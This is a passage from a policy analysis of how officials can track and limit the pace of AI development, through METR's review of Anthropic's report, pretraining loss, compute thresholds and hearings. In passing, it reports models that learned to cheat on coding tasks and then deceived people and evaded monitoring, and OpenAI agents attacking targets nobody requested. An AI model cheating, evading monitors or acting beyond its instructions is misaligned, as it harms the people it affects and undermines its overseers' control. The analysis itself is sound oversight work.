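Byrne (2026) replied the same day with a letter, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic*, asking for the unredacted report in confidence by 11 December. Byrne points out that commercial secrecy is a reason not to publish something but doesn't justify withholding it from a committee that can read it privately. This is a strong reply to White's objection, although Anthropic might still worry about leaks.

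The UK government said much less. David Reed, an MP, asked the foreign secretary about any discussions with the United States on Anthropic's decision to pause the release of its next frontier model and on proposals to let the US government temporarily halt AI development. In its answer of 3 December, published in UK Parliament's *USA* (2026), the government said that the two countries talk regularly about AI and that AISI tests leading models before release. It did not say whether either subject had come up, and it did not mention the speed of progress.

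Mowshowitz backed a suggestion by the journalist Kelsey Piper that the U.S. Congress subpoena Anthropic. A subpoena would have legal force, but lawmakers would still need someone who could interpret what they received.

### Acting on evidence that Anthropic withheld

Anthropic's reason for the redactions is plausible. If the withheld details would help competitors, publishing them could speed up the whole industry, an outcome that worries many of the people who want to read them. But Anthropic also sets the threshold, computes the AECI and decides what METR may publish, and it has commercial reasons to look fast to investors and safe to regulators.

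Anthropic's August 2026 risk report shows why officials should not rely on the public version, which said that AI was speeding up research at Anthropic, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just under 2, which Anthropic thought more likely too high than too low, but it also said that exceeding 2 overall was plausible. METR calculated a ratio of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report. An official who read only the public version would not have known how close the estimate was to 2.

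In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR concluded that the public report understated the acceleration. METR thought it plausible that the models Anthropic had on 15 July had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold, but agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low. An official can therefore take the speed seriously without treating a crossed threshold as a sign of immediate danger.

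The public AECI result is enough on its own to justify checking Anthropic's progress more often, since even at a ratio of 1.4, a year's expected progress would take less than nine months. Decisions that depend on whether the ratio is above or below 2, such as declaring that the company has met or broken a commitment, require more evidence.

For such decisions, an official can ask a second team to review the evidence. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, which a committee can use to decide what to request. METR also says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations and that its own staff and Anthropic's were unsure how to combine it, so a second team might reach a different conclusion from the same documents. In Britain, AISI is an obvious candidate because it already tests Anthropic's models before release and has staff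 who could judge the data.

Anthropic could also publish more without giving away its methods. The figure of 1.97 came from the private report, and publishing it did not show competitors how to train a model. Every few months, the company could publish such a ratio for each of its main indicators, along with the baseline period and the number of models it is based on, and let an outside evaluator confirm the calculation. Officials would still not see the underlying evidence, but they could see whether the indicators were consistent and how far each one was from 2.

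## Pretraining loss as a measure for pacing AI development

On 22 November 2026, OpenAI published pretraining loss figures for its models since 2022 and proposed that AI companies use such figures to agree on limits. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any further training. Anthropic replied on 4 December with its own figures and argued that loss alone would make a poor limit. Companies rarely share this kind of data, so the two publications gave officials records of progress that no outside tester could have produced.

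### How loss works

A language model reads text one token at a time and gives a probability to every token that could come next. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, uses the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees "I really like", and the evaluator looks up the probability it gave to "chocolate". Loss is the average of the negative natural logarithms of these probabilities over all N tokens:

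loss = −(ln p1 + ln p2 + … + ln pN) / N

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.2 to the tokens "really", "like" and "chocolate". The negative logarithms are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.61, and the loss is their average, 0.84. A better model that assigns 0.6, 0.9 and 0.3 has a loss of 0.61. Perplexity, the term OpenAI prefers, is e raised to the power of the loss. The first model's perplexity is 2.3, which means its predictions are about as uncertain as a choice between 2.3 equally likely tokens.

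Loss also measures compression. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that a computer needs about −log2(p) bits to store a token to which the model gave probability p, so a model that predicts better lets the computer store the same text in less space. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, bases his case for the measure on this link. In *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), he argues that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to compress a huge amount of text, and that other training methods mostly put that intelligence to use.

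A developer can measure loss on the same hidden text for years. OpenAI has tracked loss privately since at least 2019, and since GPT-3.5 it has tested models on internal code that it keeps out of their training data, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). Loss has a floor, because nobody can predict exactly what a programmer will type next, but unlike many benchmarks it hasn't saturated, and OpenAI's models are still improving quickly. Measuring loss also requires no human baseline or token budget, which cause many of the problems with METR's and AISI's time horizons. Its main weakness is that it has no everyday meaning for officials, who can picture a task that takes a day but not a loss of 0.76.

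### OpenAI's figures

Most of the losses in the table come from overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). The right-hand column converts each loss into the typical probability (the geometric mean) that a model gives the correct token.

| Model or range | Loss | Typical probability of the correct token |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 37% |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 40% |
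| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 42% |
| The model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics | 0.76 | 47% |
| Where Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" | 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% |

Seven percentage points separate GPT-4 from a model that solves open problems in mathematics, so small changes in loss can matter a great deal, but the numbers don't show in advance which changes will. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody on Earth predicted which capabilities would appear at which loss. Pachocki also doesn't know which capabilities will appear at a loss of 0.70.

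Pachocki nevertheless proposes "common limits", based on perplexity and other measurements, that developers would commit not to cross until they could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. One possible milestone is a successor to today's monitors, which read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Pachocki expects current auditing methods to get worse as loss falls, and models to get better at detecting when someone is testing them. If so, tying the limit to monitoring makes sense even without knowing which new capability to fear. But the proposal doesn't specify the first limit or exactly what monitoring would be good enough.

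### Seven times faster on this scale

Two days later, METR analysed the figures in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), which fitted two connected straight lines to the losses of OpenAI's models. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. The fit excludes an unreleased model, so the result doesn't depend on it.

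Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to the computing power used in training, would suggest a slowdown instead. Under these laws, each doubling of computing power lowers loss by less than the last, so steady growth in computing power produces smaller gains each year. A sharp acceleration therefore suggests much faster growth in computing power, better training methods, or both. Pachocki thinks an "avalanche" of fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come as soon as 2027.

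Starting from a loss of 0.76, a developer would take almost three years to reach 0.70 at the old rate, but less than five months at the new one. The new rate is based on only about nine months of releases, so an official should treat the earlier date as a reason to prepare rather than as a forecast.

Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford, worries that the graph's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this, but notes that OpenAI admits its test text is small. OpenAI also changed its tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for this. If the new tokenizer split the test code into 3% fewer tokens, each token would carry more information, and loss would rise by about 0.027 with no change in the model. That would hide more than a year of progress at the old rate. An uncorrected change in 2024 could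 have made the early line too flat and the sevenfold ratio too high, but it couldn't have caused the steep fall in 2026.

Even a perfectly measured ratio of seven wouldn't mean that AI is improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz points out that OpenAI's pretraining loss hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which were released almost three years apart. Over roughly the same period, METR's longest time horizon rose from about four minutes to about five hours. Epoch AI found that growth in its capability index sped up by about 90% in April 2024, when OpenAI's loss was barely changing. An official who watched only loss would have missed that acceleration, and might overreact to the one in 2026.

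A briefer could say, "METR calculates that since February 2026, OpenAI's models have improved at predicting unseen computer code about seven times as fast as they did from 2022 through 2025. The models were measured before the later training that adds many of their abilities."

### Similar loss, different capability

Training after pretraining is mainly reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and developers reward it for good results. Pretraining loss doesn't measure what the model gains from this later training. This is the first of three drawbacks that Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, raises in the company's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, but argues that a limit needs more than this.

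The evidence is a set of models with known pretraining losses and scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index. *Anthropic の研究* (oaoage, 2026), a Japanese summary, lists the models.

| Model | Pretraining loss | AECI score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | About 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | About 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | About 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | About 0.876 | 137 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Nearly the same for all three Claude models | 130 |
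| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | | 140 |

Between GPT-4o and o3, pretraining loss fell by 0.002 while the capability score rose by 22 points. A limit of 0.88 on loss would have stopped GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, even though o3 scored 12 points higher. The scores come from Anthropic's own index, but this mismatch doesn't depend on the index's exact scale. Epoch AI also links the 2024 acceleration in capabilities to reinforcement learning and to models using more computing power while they answer. It suggests the coding test WeirdML V2 may have shown no acceleration because recent reinforcement learning had not focused on conditions like the test's.

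Kaplan's second objection is that a developer can shift the measured loss by changing how it sets up training or formats the test. The third is that a limit on loss would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path". A model trained for reward can learn to earn it by cheating. *预训练损失为啥防不住强化学习带来的AI失对齐风险呢？* (极客慢生活, 2026), a Chinese commentary on the post, cites Anthropic research from November 2025 in which models that learned to cheat on programming tasks went on to deceive people and evade monitoring. That research supports the worry about reinforcement learning, but it doesn't show that a limit would lead companies to do much more of it than they already plan to.

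Anthropic proposes tracking several measures together: overall capability after all training, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI is speeding up AI research. It also says it will share data with OpenAI and others. Four days before the reply, Mowshowitz had complained that Anthropic preferred capability tests but hadn't named a concrete alternative to loss. The new list only partly addresses his complaint, because it doesn't set a limit for any of the measures.

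### Why only the shapes compare

Anthropic's curve runs from Claude 1 to its latest internal models and, like OpenAI's, shows loss falling over time. But officials can't compare the two curves to see which company is ahead. Each company tests its models on its own code, and some code is easier to predict. The companies also split text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic uses many more tokens per word, which lowers its loss per token.

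Suppose two companies have equally good models and test them on the same file. Company A splits the file into 1,000 tokens and company B into 1,300. Each model's total surprise, the sum of the negative log probabilities it assigns to the tokens, is 900. A year later, both companies have cut the total to 810.

| | Company A | Company B |
|---|---|---|
| Loss at the start | 0.90 | 0.69 |
| Loss a year later | 0.81 | 0.62 |
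| Fall in loss | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Fall as a percentage | 10% | 10% |

Company B starts inside Pachocki's 0.68–0.70 window, although its model is no better. Loss levels therefore can't be compared between companies, but each company's curve still shows how its progress has changed, as long as the company keeps the same test and tokenizer. The table shows that percentage changes in loss can be compared between companies, as can how much steeper a curve has become, but the raw fall in loss can't. Several summaries of Kaplan's post are therefore only partly right that the slopes can be compared. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) says more accurately that only the curves' shapes can be compared.

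This is a problem for common limits, because a limit has to be set at a particular loss value. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters instead of tokens would remove the effect of the tokenizer, and OpenAI employees quickly replied to critics that this adjustment wasn't hard. But it wouldn't remove the effect of different test files. To deal with that, the companies would need to share a test text that none of them had trained on, or each would need its own limit and someone to judge whether the limits were equally strict.

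### What Anthropic measured in September

Anthropic had already published another set of measurements on 17 September. *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how much AI research AI itself does, how well people oversee AI agents' actions, and how the company divides its computing power. Unlike loss and capability scores, these measurements describe how a company builds its models rather than the models themselves.

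*Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development* (Wheatley, 2026) explains the reasons for each metric. AI agents now hand parts of their work to other agents, so people may lose track of what the agents are doing. AI could also move from collaborating with researchers to leading them, for example by deciding what to study next. How a company divides its computing power shows where it is putting its effort. Anthropic also published its methods so that other companies could measure the same things.

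The measure of oversight gives regulators something OpenAI's proposal lacks, because a rule that makes companies wait until monitoring catches up needs a measure of monitoring as well as one of capability. But Anthropic's September figures cover only one point in time, and the company expects them to change if companies coordinate to slow down. Until Anthropic repeats the measurements using the same definitions, officials can't tell whether oversight is catching up with AI's share of the work or falling further behind.

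### The argument in Washington

These figures appeared during a campaign to slow AI development. On 28 July 2026, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for "deliberately" pacing automated AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, endorsed pacing in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons for his change of mind: AI had been advancing much faster since the summer, mainly because it was helping to build its successors, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had carried out cyberattacks on targets nobody had asked them to attack.

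The September plan has three steps: evaluators with employee-like access inside each company, common limits among companies in democracies, and coordination with authoritarian governments where possible. Amodei thought that spending even an extra year or two on making AI safer could greatly reduce the risk. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed the call.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) proposes five principles for legislation. Companies would have to assess risks, submit models to mandatory testing and admit embedded evaluators. A "speed limit" would prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement, and another rule would moderate the pace of the whole industry. Amodei still opposes stopping or pausing AI development, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

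The speed limit could require a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model may help build the next one. At METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months, the length of task that models can do grows by about 45% in 60 days and 75% in 90, so the wait is long enough to matter. Anthropic already waits 14 days, according to *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026). Task length grows by about 9% in that time. Anthropic also postponed training its next model from November to January. Its 14-day wait is still much shorter than 60 days, which fits Amodei's argument that voluntary restraint isn't enough because a company that waits alone loses ground to the others.

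Officials can check whether a company has observed a waiting period more easily than they can check a loss score, because they need only the dates and a record of how the company uses the model. But they would still have to decide which models are strong enough to require a wait. If they used pretraining loss to decide, o3 would hardly have counted as an advance on GPT-4o and would have faced no wait.

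Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026) reports that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that companies shape rules to suit themselves. The charge has some merit, because the companies proposing limits could more easily afford testing and evaluators than a new competitor could. But a limit on the most advanced models restricts the leading companies first and gives those behind them time to catch up.

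The choice of measure seems to pose a more specific danger. A limit on loss per token would restrict Anthropic sooner than OpenAI for models of the same quality, while a limit on the AECI would let Anthropic calculate the score used to limit its rivals. A company's preferred measure could favor it even if the company is acting in good faith. If Congress adopts a limit, it could reduce this risk by having a body outside the companies choose and calculate the measure.

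It is uncertain whether Congress will act. Democrats take control of both chambers in January 2027, and a spokesperson for Senator Chuck Schumer says AI will be a top priority. Steven Cohen of Columbia University, quoted by Stanton, expects the administration to veto anything Congress passes. Stanton also quotes Shobita Parthasarathy of the University of Michigan, who thinks some Republicans may now cooperate. The White House hasn't rejected every form of restraint. Amodei says its Accord on Super Intelligence advocated industry-wide steps similar to embedded evaluators, and Altman says companies agreed under it to establish safety standards.

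### From forecast to limit

Loss worked well as a forecast while companies used it privately, because a developer that fooled itself about its models would only have wasted money. A limit on loss would change the incentive, because a company that wants to continue development would prefer its model to look worse at predicting text than it is. Evaluators normally look for inflated scores, since companies usually want their models to do well on tests.

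A developer can easily make a model look worse than it is. If the model set aside 3% of its probability for random tokens, its loss would rise by about 0.03, since −ln(0.97) is 0.03. A model at 0.68 would then score 0.71, just outside Pachocki's window, and the developer could remove the change afterwards. At the recent rate of progress, lowering loss by 0.03 takes more than two months. The developer could also train on somewhat less code, which would raise the model's loss on a code test without necessarily making it much less capable elsewhere.

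In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could raise perplexity while barely hurting the capabilities it cares about. Davidmanheim replies that loss is harder to manipulate than most alternatives, though still easy for someone trying to sabotage the score. These positions are compatible. Loss is fairly safe from accidental distortion, but a rule based on it has to withstand deliberate manipulation.

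Companies could also obey the limit and still undermine its purpose. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes Anthropic's warning that companies could spend the waiting time finding better ways to train models. Once the limit was lifted, they might make several steps' worth of progress at once, leaving officials less time to react than they would have had without a limit. A limit on loss would also fail to cover reinforcement learning, a weakness Caputo saw in laws based on the scale of pretraining. It would, however, cover improvements in pretraining that need no extra computing power.

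Stein-Perlman would instead limit computing power or delay the use of new models. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) propose limiting the total computing power a company uses to improve capabilities. They want a definition that still applies when companies relabel their work, and would rather count some harmless research than miss research that speeds up AI. Anthropic itself describes computing power as one of the most verifiable inputs to AI research.

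The limit would have to cover research as a whole, because a limit on single training runs could miss important models. Kaplan reports that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 Claude models with fewer than 10^26 operations, including some that advanced the frontier. Better algorithms have driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, but researchers need computing power to find them.

The Rupture Brief points out that under a limit on loss, each company would score itself on its own private code, and that OpenAI names no outside verifier. Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, also named none in their 30 November essay, where they wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September. Kaplan's post does mention embedded evaluators. They could keep their own private text, run each company's model on it before reinforcement learning, and report the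 loss per character. This would put all the companies on one scale and make it harder to tune a model to the test, though evaluators would also need to inspect the training process for deliberate sabotage.

Companies may object to publishing the results, as Anthropic did with much of the evidence in METR's assessment. But enforcing a limit requires less disclosure than reporting a trend, because the evaluator could tell a regulator whether a model had crossed the limit without revealing its score or how the company trained it.

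## Trend claims in laws and legislative hearings

The limits that OpenAI and Anthropic discuss and Amodei's plan for legislation are only proposals. Existing laws on frontier models in Europe, California and New York rely mainly on a fixed threshold for the amount of computation used to train a model. The EU's code of practice also calls for developers to forecast when their models will become riskier. None of the rules in the table ties a duty to a doubling time or any other rate of progress.

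| Rule | What it depends on | Type | Who can change it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, presumption of systemic risk | More than 10^25 operations in training | Fixed number | The Commission, "when necessary" |
| EU code of practice, risk tiers | Measured capabilities of a model | Snapshot | The developer |
| EU code of practice, timeline estimates | When a model will exceed the highest tier reached so far | Forecast | The developer, which reviews it at least once a year |
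| California's SB 53 | More than 10^26 operations in training | Fixed number | The legislature, after yearly recommendations |
| New York's RAISE Act | California's definition | Fixed number | The legislature; a new state office can also make rules |

### Why lawmakers chose training compute

A regulator who wants to examine a risky model before its release has to pick it out before any test results exist. Heim and Koessler (2024) argued in *Training Compute Thresholds* that training compute, the amount of computation used to train a model, was the most suitable measure available. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) give four reasons for using it in a study of the same name for the European Commission's research centre. More computation has generally produced more capable models. Developers can estimate the figure before training starts. Outsiders such as cloud companies can check it without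 seeing how the model works. And because computation is expensive, a threshold mostly affects companies with a lot of money.

A compute threshold therefore assumes that a past trend will continue and, as Caputo warned, that assumption has become less reliable. In an essay written with contributors from Google DeepMind, Epoch AI says that pretraining made up 90–99% of a model's training compute when legislators drafted the AI Act. OpenAI then trained o1 to reason, probably starting from GPT-4o and adding less than 10% to its pretraining compute. The score on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, rose from 48% to 77%. Part of the gain came from letting o1 think for longer, which adds nothing to training compute. Epoch AI's compute figures are guesses, because OpenAI hasn't published its own, but it thinks that using the same amount of compute for more pretraining would have achieved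 almost nothing.

Suppose a developer uses 9 × 10^24 operations for pretraining and another 10% for reasoning. The total is 9.9 × 10^24, just below the EU threshold, although the model may now be far more capable. The law counts the extra operations the same as all the others.

Developers can also train a small model to imitate a large one, a method called distillation. An early example, DistilBERT, kept 97% of the larger model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute. Rules typically count only the compute used to train the small model. Tools such as a web browser or a coding environment can also make a model more capable without further training.

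Epoch AI still considers compute useful for choosing which models to examine more closely. But it doubts that lawmakers can fix the problem just by updating the number, because developers keep changing what they spend compute on.

### Amending the EU threshold

Article 51(3) of the EU AI Act requires the Commission to amend the threshold "when necessary" to reflect the state of the art. The Commission can do this through a delegated act, which lets it change details of a law without new legislation. The article mentions better algorithms and hardware as reasons for a change, but sets no schedule or formula.

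In July 2025, the experts who led the drafting of the code of practice's safety chapter asked for a change. In their statement, included in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*, they said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 developers and cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed the threshold within a few years. They also complained that it was "nobody's job" at the EU's AI Office to follow frontier AI, and asked for a foresight unit.

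Erben and colleagues recommend raising the threshold to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. They report that training compute for notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that rate, a tenfold increase in the threshold offsets only about a year and a half of growth.

Erben and colleagues also suggest linking the threshold to the size of leading models, for example by setting it at a tenth of the largest known training run, so that it follows the trend automatically. But one company could then free all its competitors from the rules by training a single model ten times as large as theirs. The more robust version they propose uses the growth trend across frontier models, which would largely avoid this problem.

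Whether an amendment should raise or lower the threshold depends on the threshold's purpose. Suppose the computation used in frontier training runs grows 4.5-fold a year, while better algorithms cut the computation needed for any given capability by two-thirds a year. Over two years, the threshold would have to rise from 10^25 to about 2 × 10^26 to keep covering only the most advanced models, but fall to about 10^24 to keep covering every model as capable as those it covered at the start.

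Erben and colleagues prefer to single out the 10 to 20 most advanced models, partly because regulators can examine only a limited number. But a training compute threshold of 10^26 floating-point operations may be too high. By Kaplan's count, most of Anthropic's 2026 models stayed below it, so the Commission would have had to designate the most advanced of them individually.

The Commission has been slow to act. In February 2026, it included a review of the threshold among its priorities for the year (LexisNexis, *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation*, 2026). In April it still hadn't committed to an update, although experts and EU governments had urged one (Bertuzzi, *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, 2026). A short MLex notice, *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold*, mentions plans to brief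 national governments in September. No amendment seems to have followed by early December.

Bertuzzi points out that adapting the rules can conflict with legal predictability. A company planning next year's training run wants to know now which rules will apply. A published formula would serve it better than irregular amendments, because the company could calculate next year's threshold itself.

### Forecasts under the EU code of practice

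The code is a voluntary way for developers of the most advanced models to comply with the AI Act. Developers that sign it agree to define tiers for each major risk, based on measurable capabilities, including at least one tier that the model hasn't reached. They must then estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. The estimate can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and they must explain the reasons, assumptions and uncertainties behind it. The AI Office receives the estimate without redactions.

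These requirements are sensible, but they don't specify a method. A developer could extend a capability trend, survey its staff or rely on a manager's judgement. The code lists trend forecasts among the ways to gather information about a risk, but its examples (algorithmic efficiency, computing power, data and energy) are all inputs. An official who receives an estimate should therefore ask which measured capability, if any, it is based on.

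Developers must reassess their safety frameworks every 12 months, or sooner if they have reason to think a framework is no longer adequate. With a doubling time of 3.6 months, task length grows about tenfold in 12 months, so the duty to reassess sooner could matter more than the yearly deadline.

The code also requires developers to include a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable. The margin has to allow for "capability improvements after the time of assessment" and for the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". A developer whose models have reached new tiers earlier than it predicted should therefore set a wider margin. To check this, the AI Office would have to keep each forecast and compare it with what happened.

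That record would also discourage developers from making forecasts that suit them. A developer has to describe the safeguards it will need at each tier, so forecasting a late date for reaching a tier gives it a reason to put off building them.

In March 2026, the developers that had signed the code discussed combining their estimates into an industry-wide forecast, according to CADE's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*. Pooling would reduce the effect of any one company's mistakes and could keep its plans confidential. But an average can be much later than the earliest expected date, which matters most. If three companies expect to reach a tier in 6, 12 and 24 months, the average is 14 months, but the first such model is expected in six. CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* describes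 the next meeting, in July, without mentioning pooled forecasts.

### Yearly review in California

California's SB 53, enacted in September 2025, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 operations, counting operations used in any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The law gives extra duties to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

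In the law's findings, the legislature declared a need "to track the frontier" of AI research. Each year, starting by 1 January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definition, which doesn't change automatically. The state's list of required reports, *Report Section 22757.14 of the Business and Professions Code*, shows the deadline but no report so far.

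An earlier version of the bill would have let the attorney general use regulations to change which developers it covered. Legislators replaced that power with the yearly recommendations, according to a bill analysis from the California Assembly. It is reasonable for elected representatives to decide who has to obey the law, but any change in coverage now has to pass the legislature.

There is already a good reason for the first review to recommend changing the definition. If Kaplan's count uses California's method, most of Anthropic's 2026 models aren't "frontier models" under SB 53, and Anthropic doesn't have to publish the state's transparency reports for them. California's threshold may miss some of the best models, and the EU's is likely to cover too many.

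The department might still keep a compute threshold. It has to consider whether developers can tell in advance that the law covers them, whether the test is simple, and whether outsiders can verify it. Compute meets these criteria better than a time horizon, which nobody can measure until the model exists.

Another part of SB 53 could let officials track a trend. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, large developers must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. If a developer used the same measures every time, officials could see how quickly the results were changing. The public couldn't see this, because the summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

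New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. As first passed, it applied to models that used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. The final version adopts California's definition of covered models, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. It also lets a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services make rules, the law firm Wiley reports in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). If those rules can change the definition, New York could respond to a trend faster than California.

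### A doubling time before Congress

Samuel Hammond, chief economist of the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, told a House subcommittee on 17 September 2025 that the length of tasks AI agents can perform doubles "roughly every four to seven months", a figure from METR, and that this trend had held for six years (transcript in House Oversight Committee, *Shaping Tomorrow*, 2025). He said GPT-5 could do tasks that took engineers 2 hours 17 minutes. If the trend continued, he said, in 8 to 14 months agents would be able to do a full eight-hour day's work.

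Hammond followed good practice in naming the source, giving a starting value, stating the condition and offering dates that anyone could check. But the testimony left out the 50% success rate and merged two trends, a seven-month rate that had held for six years and a rate of about four months that applied only to recent models.

Hammond's forecast was for some time between May and November 2026. In February, METR's central estimate of Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 50% success was already 12 hours, so by that measure Hammond was probably too cautious. At 80% success, the model's horizon was only about an hour. A member who took "autonomously perform" to mean reliable work would have judged the forecast very differently.

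None of the six members who spoke in the first round of questions took up the doubling time or the forecast. The chair, Nancy Mace, asked Hammond about energy and then about Elon Musk's prediction that the "singularity" could come as early as 2026. Hammond called that "a pretty aggressive expectation" and leaned towards 2029 for human-level AI. John McGuire later told Hammond, "you said you think singularity, based on your experience, will be 2026". McGuire then asked the other witnesses for their dates, and Hammond didn't correct him during the answers that followed.

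Hammond had made the mistake easier by mentioning so many dates: the end of 2025 for superhuman AI mathematicians, eight to 14 months for a day's work, another expert's forecast of late 2026 or early 2027, 2029, and "this decade". A witness who wants members to remember a date should probably give only one and say exactly what will happen by then.

Another witness, Kinsey Fabrizio of the Consumer Technology Association, wanted Congress to stop states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. Ten years is about 17 doublings at the slower of Hammond's rates, which is too many to extrapolate, but a member could have asked whether a ten-year pause made sense if agents might do a full day's work within 14 months. Mace instead asked Fabrizio why the pause mattered and agreed that differing state laws make business difficult. Eli Crane cited warnings that AI would take 30% of the workforce by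 2045, and nobody compared that date with Hammond's either.

Crane asked Hammond what regulation would be responsible. Hammond's first recommendation was to monitor frontier capabilities, so that the government wouldn't be "the last one to know".

Earlier that summer, Jack Clark, Anthropic's head of policy, made a bolder forecast to another House committee. Mowshowitz's *Congress Asks Better Questions* quotes him as saying that AI resembling "a country of geniuses in a data center" might be buildable by late 2026 or early 2027. This forecast is harder to check than Hammond's because no test shows when AI has reached that level.

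Members engaged more with the prospect of powerful AI than with Clark's forecast of when it would arrive. Nathaniel Moran said that AI systems would soon be able to "conduct their own research and development" and asked about the strategic surprise this might cause. Jill Tokuda brought up superintelligence but left no time for an answer. When Tokuda asked about AI's broader effects, Clark, in Mowshowitz's paraphrase, suggested talking again in three or four years, which by Clark's forecast could be well after powerful AI arrived.

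The forecast was most relevant to a real decision when Darin LaHood asked Clark about a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Clark replied that powerful AI was coming soon and that a moratorium without federal rules would leave a vacuum. Congress dropped the moratorium from its budget bill around that time, but the exchange doesn't show that the forecast influenced that decision.

There is little evidence that trend figures have influenced legislation. California's legislature cited "advances in AI model capabilities" in its findings for SB 53, but gave no rate of progress. British ministers used AISI's cyber figure to urge businesses to act, but did not tie a legal duty to it. A figure can change how legislators think without appearing in a law, but neither House hearing shows that a doubling time did so.

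### How many months behind

Members of Congress often ask how far ahead of China the United States is. Ritchie Torres, for example, asked Clark how close China was to matching the leading chipmaking companies, and Clark said it was several years behind. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the government's AI testing body, also measures gaps in time when it reports how many months one country's models trail another's.

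An evaluator can calculate the lag between two countries by taking the trailing country's new model, finding when the leading country first released a model that scored as well, and counting the months between the two releases. If American models first scored 145 on an index in June and a Chinese model reaches 145 in December, the lag is six months.

This avoids Lewis's objection to capability scores because the evaluator only needs to know which of two models did better. Rescaling the scores doesn't change the lag as long as their order stays the same.

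The gap in capability can grow even when the lag in time stays the same. With a six-month lag, the leader's models can do tasks 1.8 times as long as the follower's can if task length doubles every seven months, and 3.2 times as long if it doubles every 3.6 months. An official who hears that the lag is "still six months" could wrongly conclude that the capability gap hasn't changed.

A lag also depends on the test. AISI found GLM-5.2 to be about four months behind on one test and about seven on another. The date matters too, since a lag of six months becomes eight if the trailing country releases nothing better for two months. The lag also covers only released models, and the leading laboratories may have stronger unreleased ones.

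Like AISI's lag for open-weight models, the number is most useful for estimating how much time defenders have, in this case if American companies withhold a dangerous capability. Defenders may have less time than the current lag if the trailing developers are catching up, so a briefing should also give the previous lag.

### When adoption sets the pace

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (November 2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect capabilities to keep improving quickly, but argue that changes in people and organisations, more than capability, will determine how soon AI affects society. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on easily verified tasks and on open-ended ones. If they are right, an official who plans from METR's graph could expect many effects years too early.

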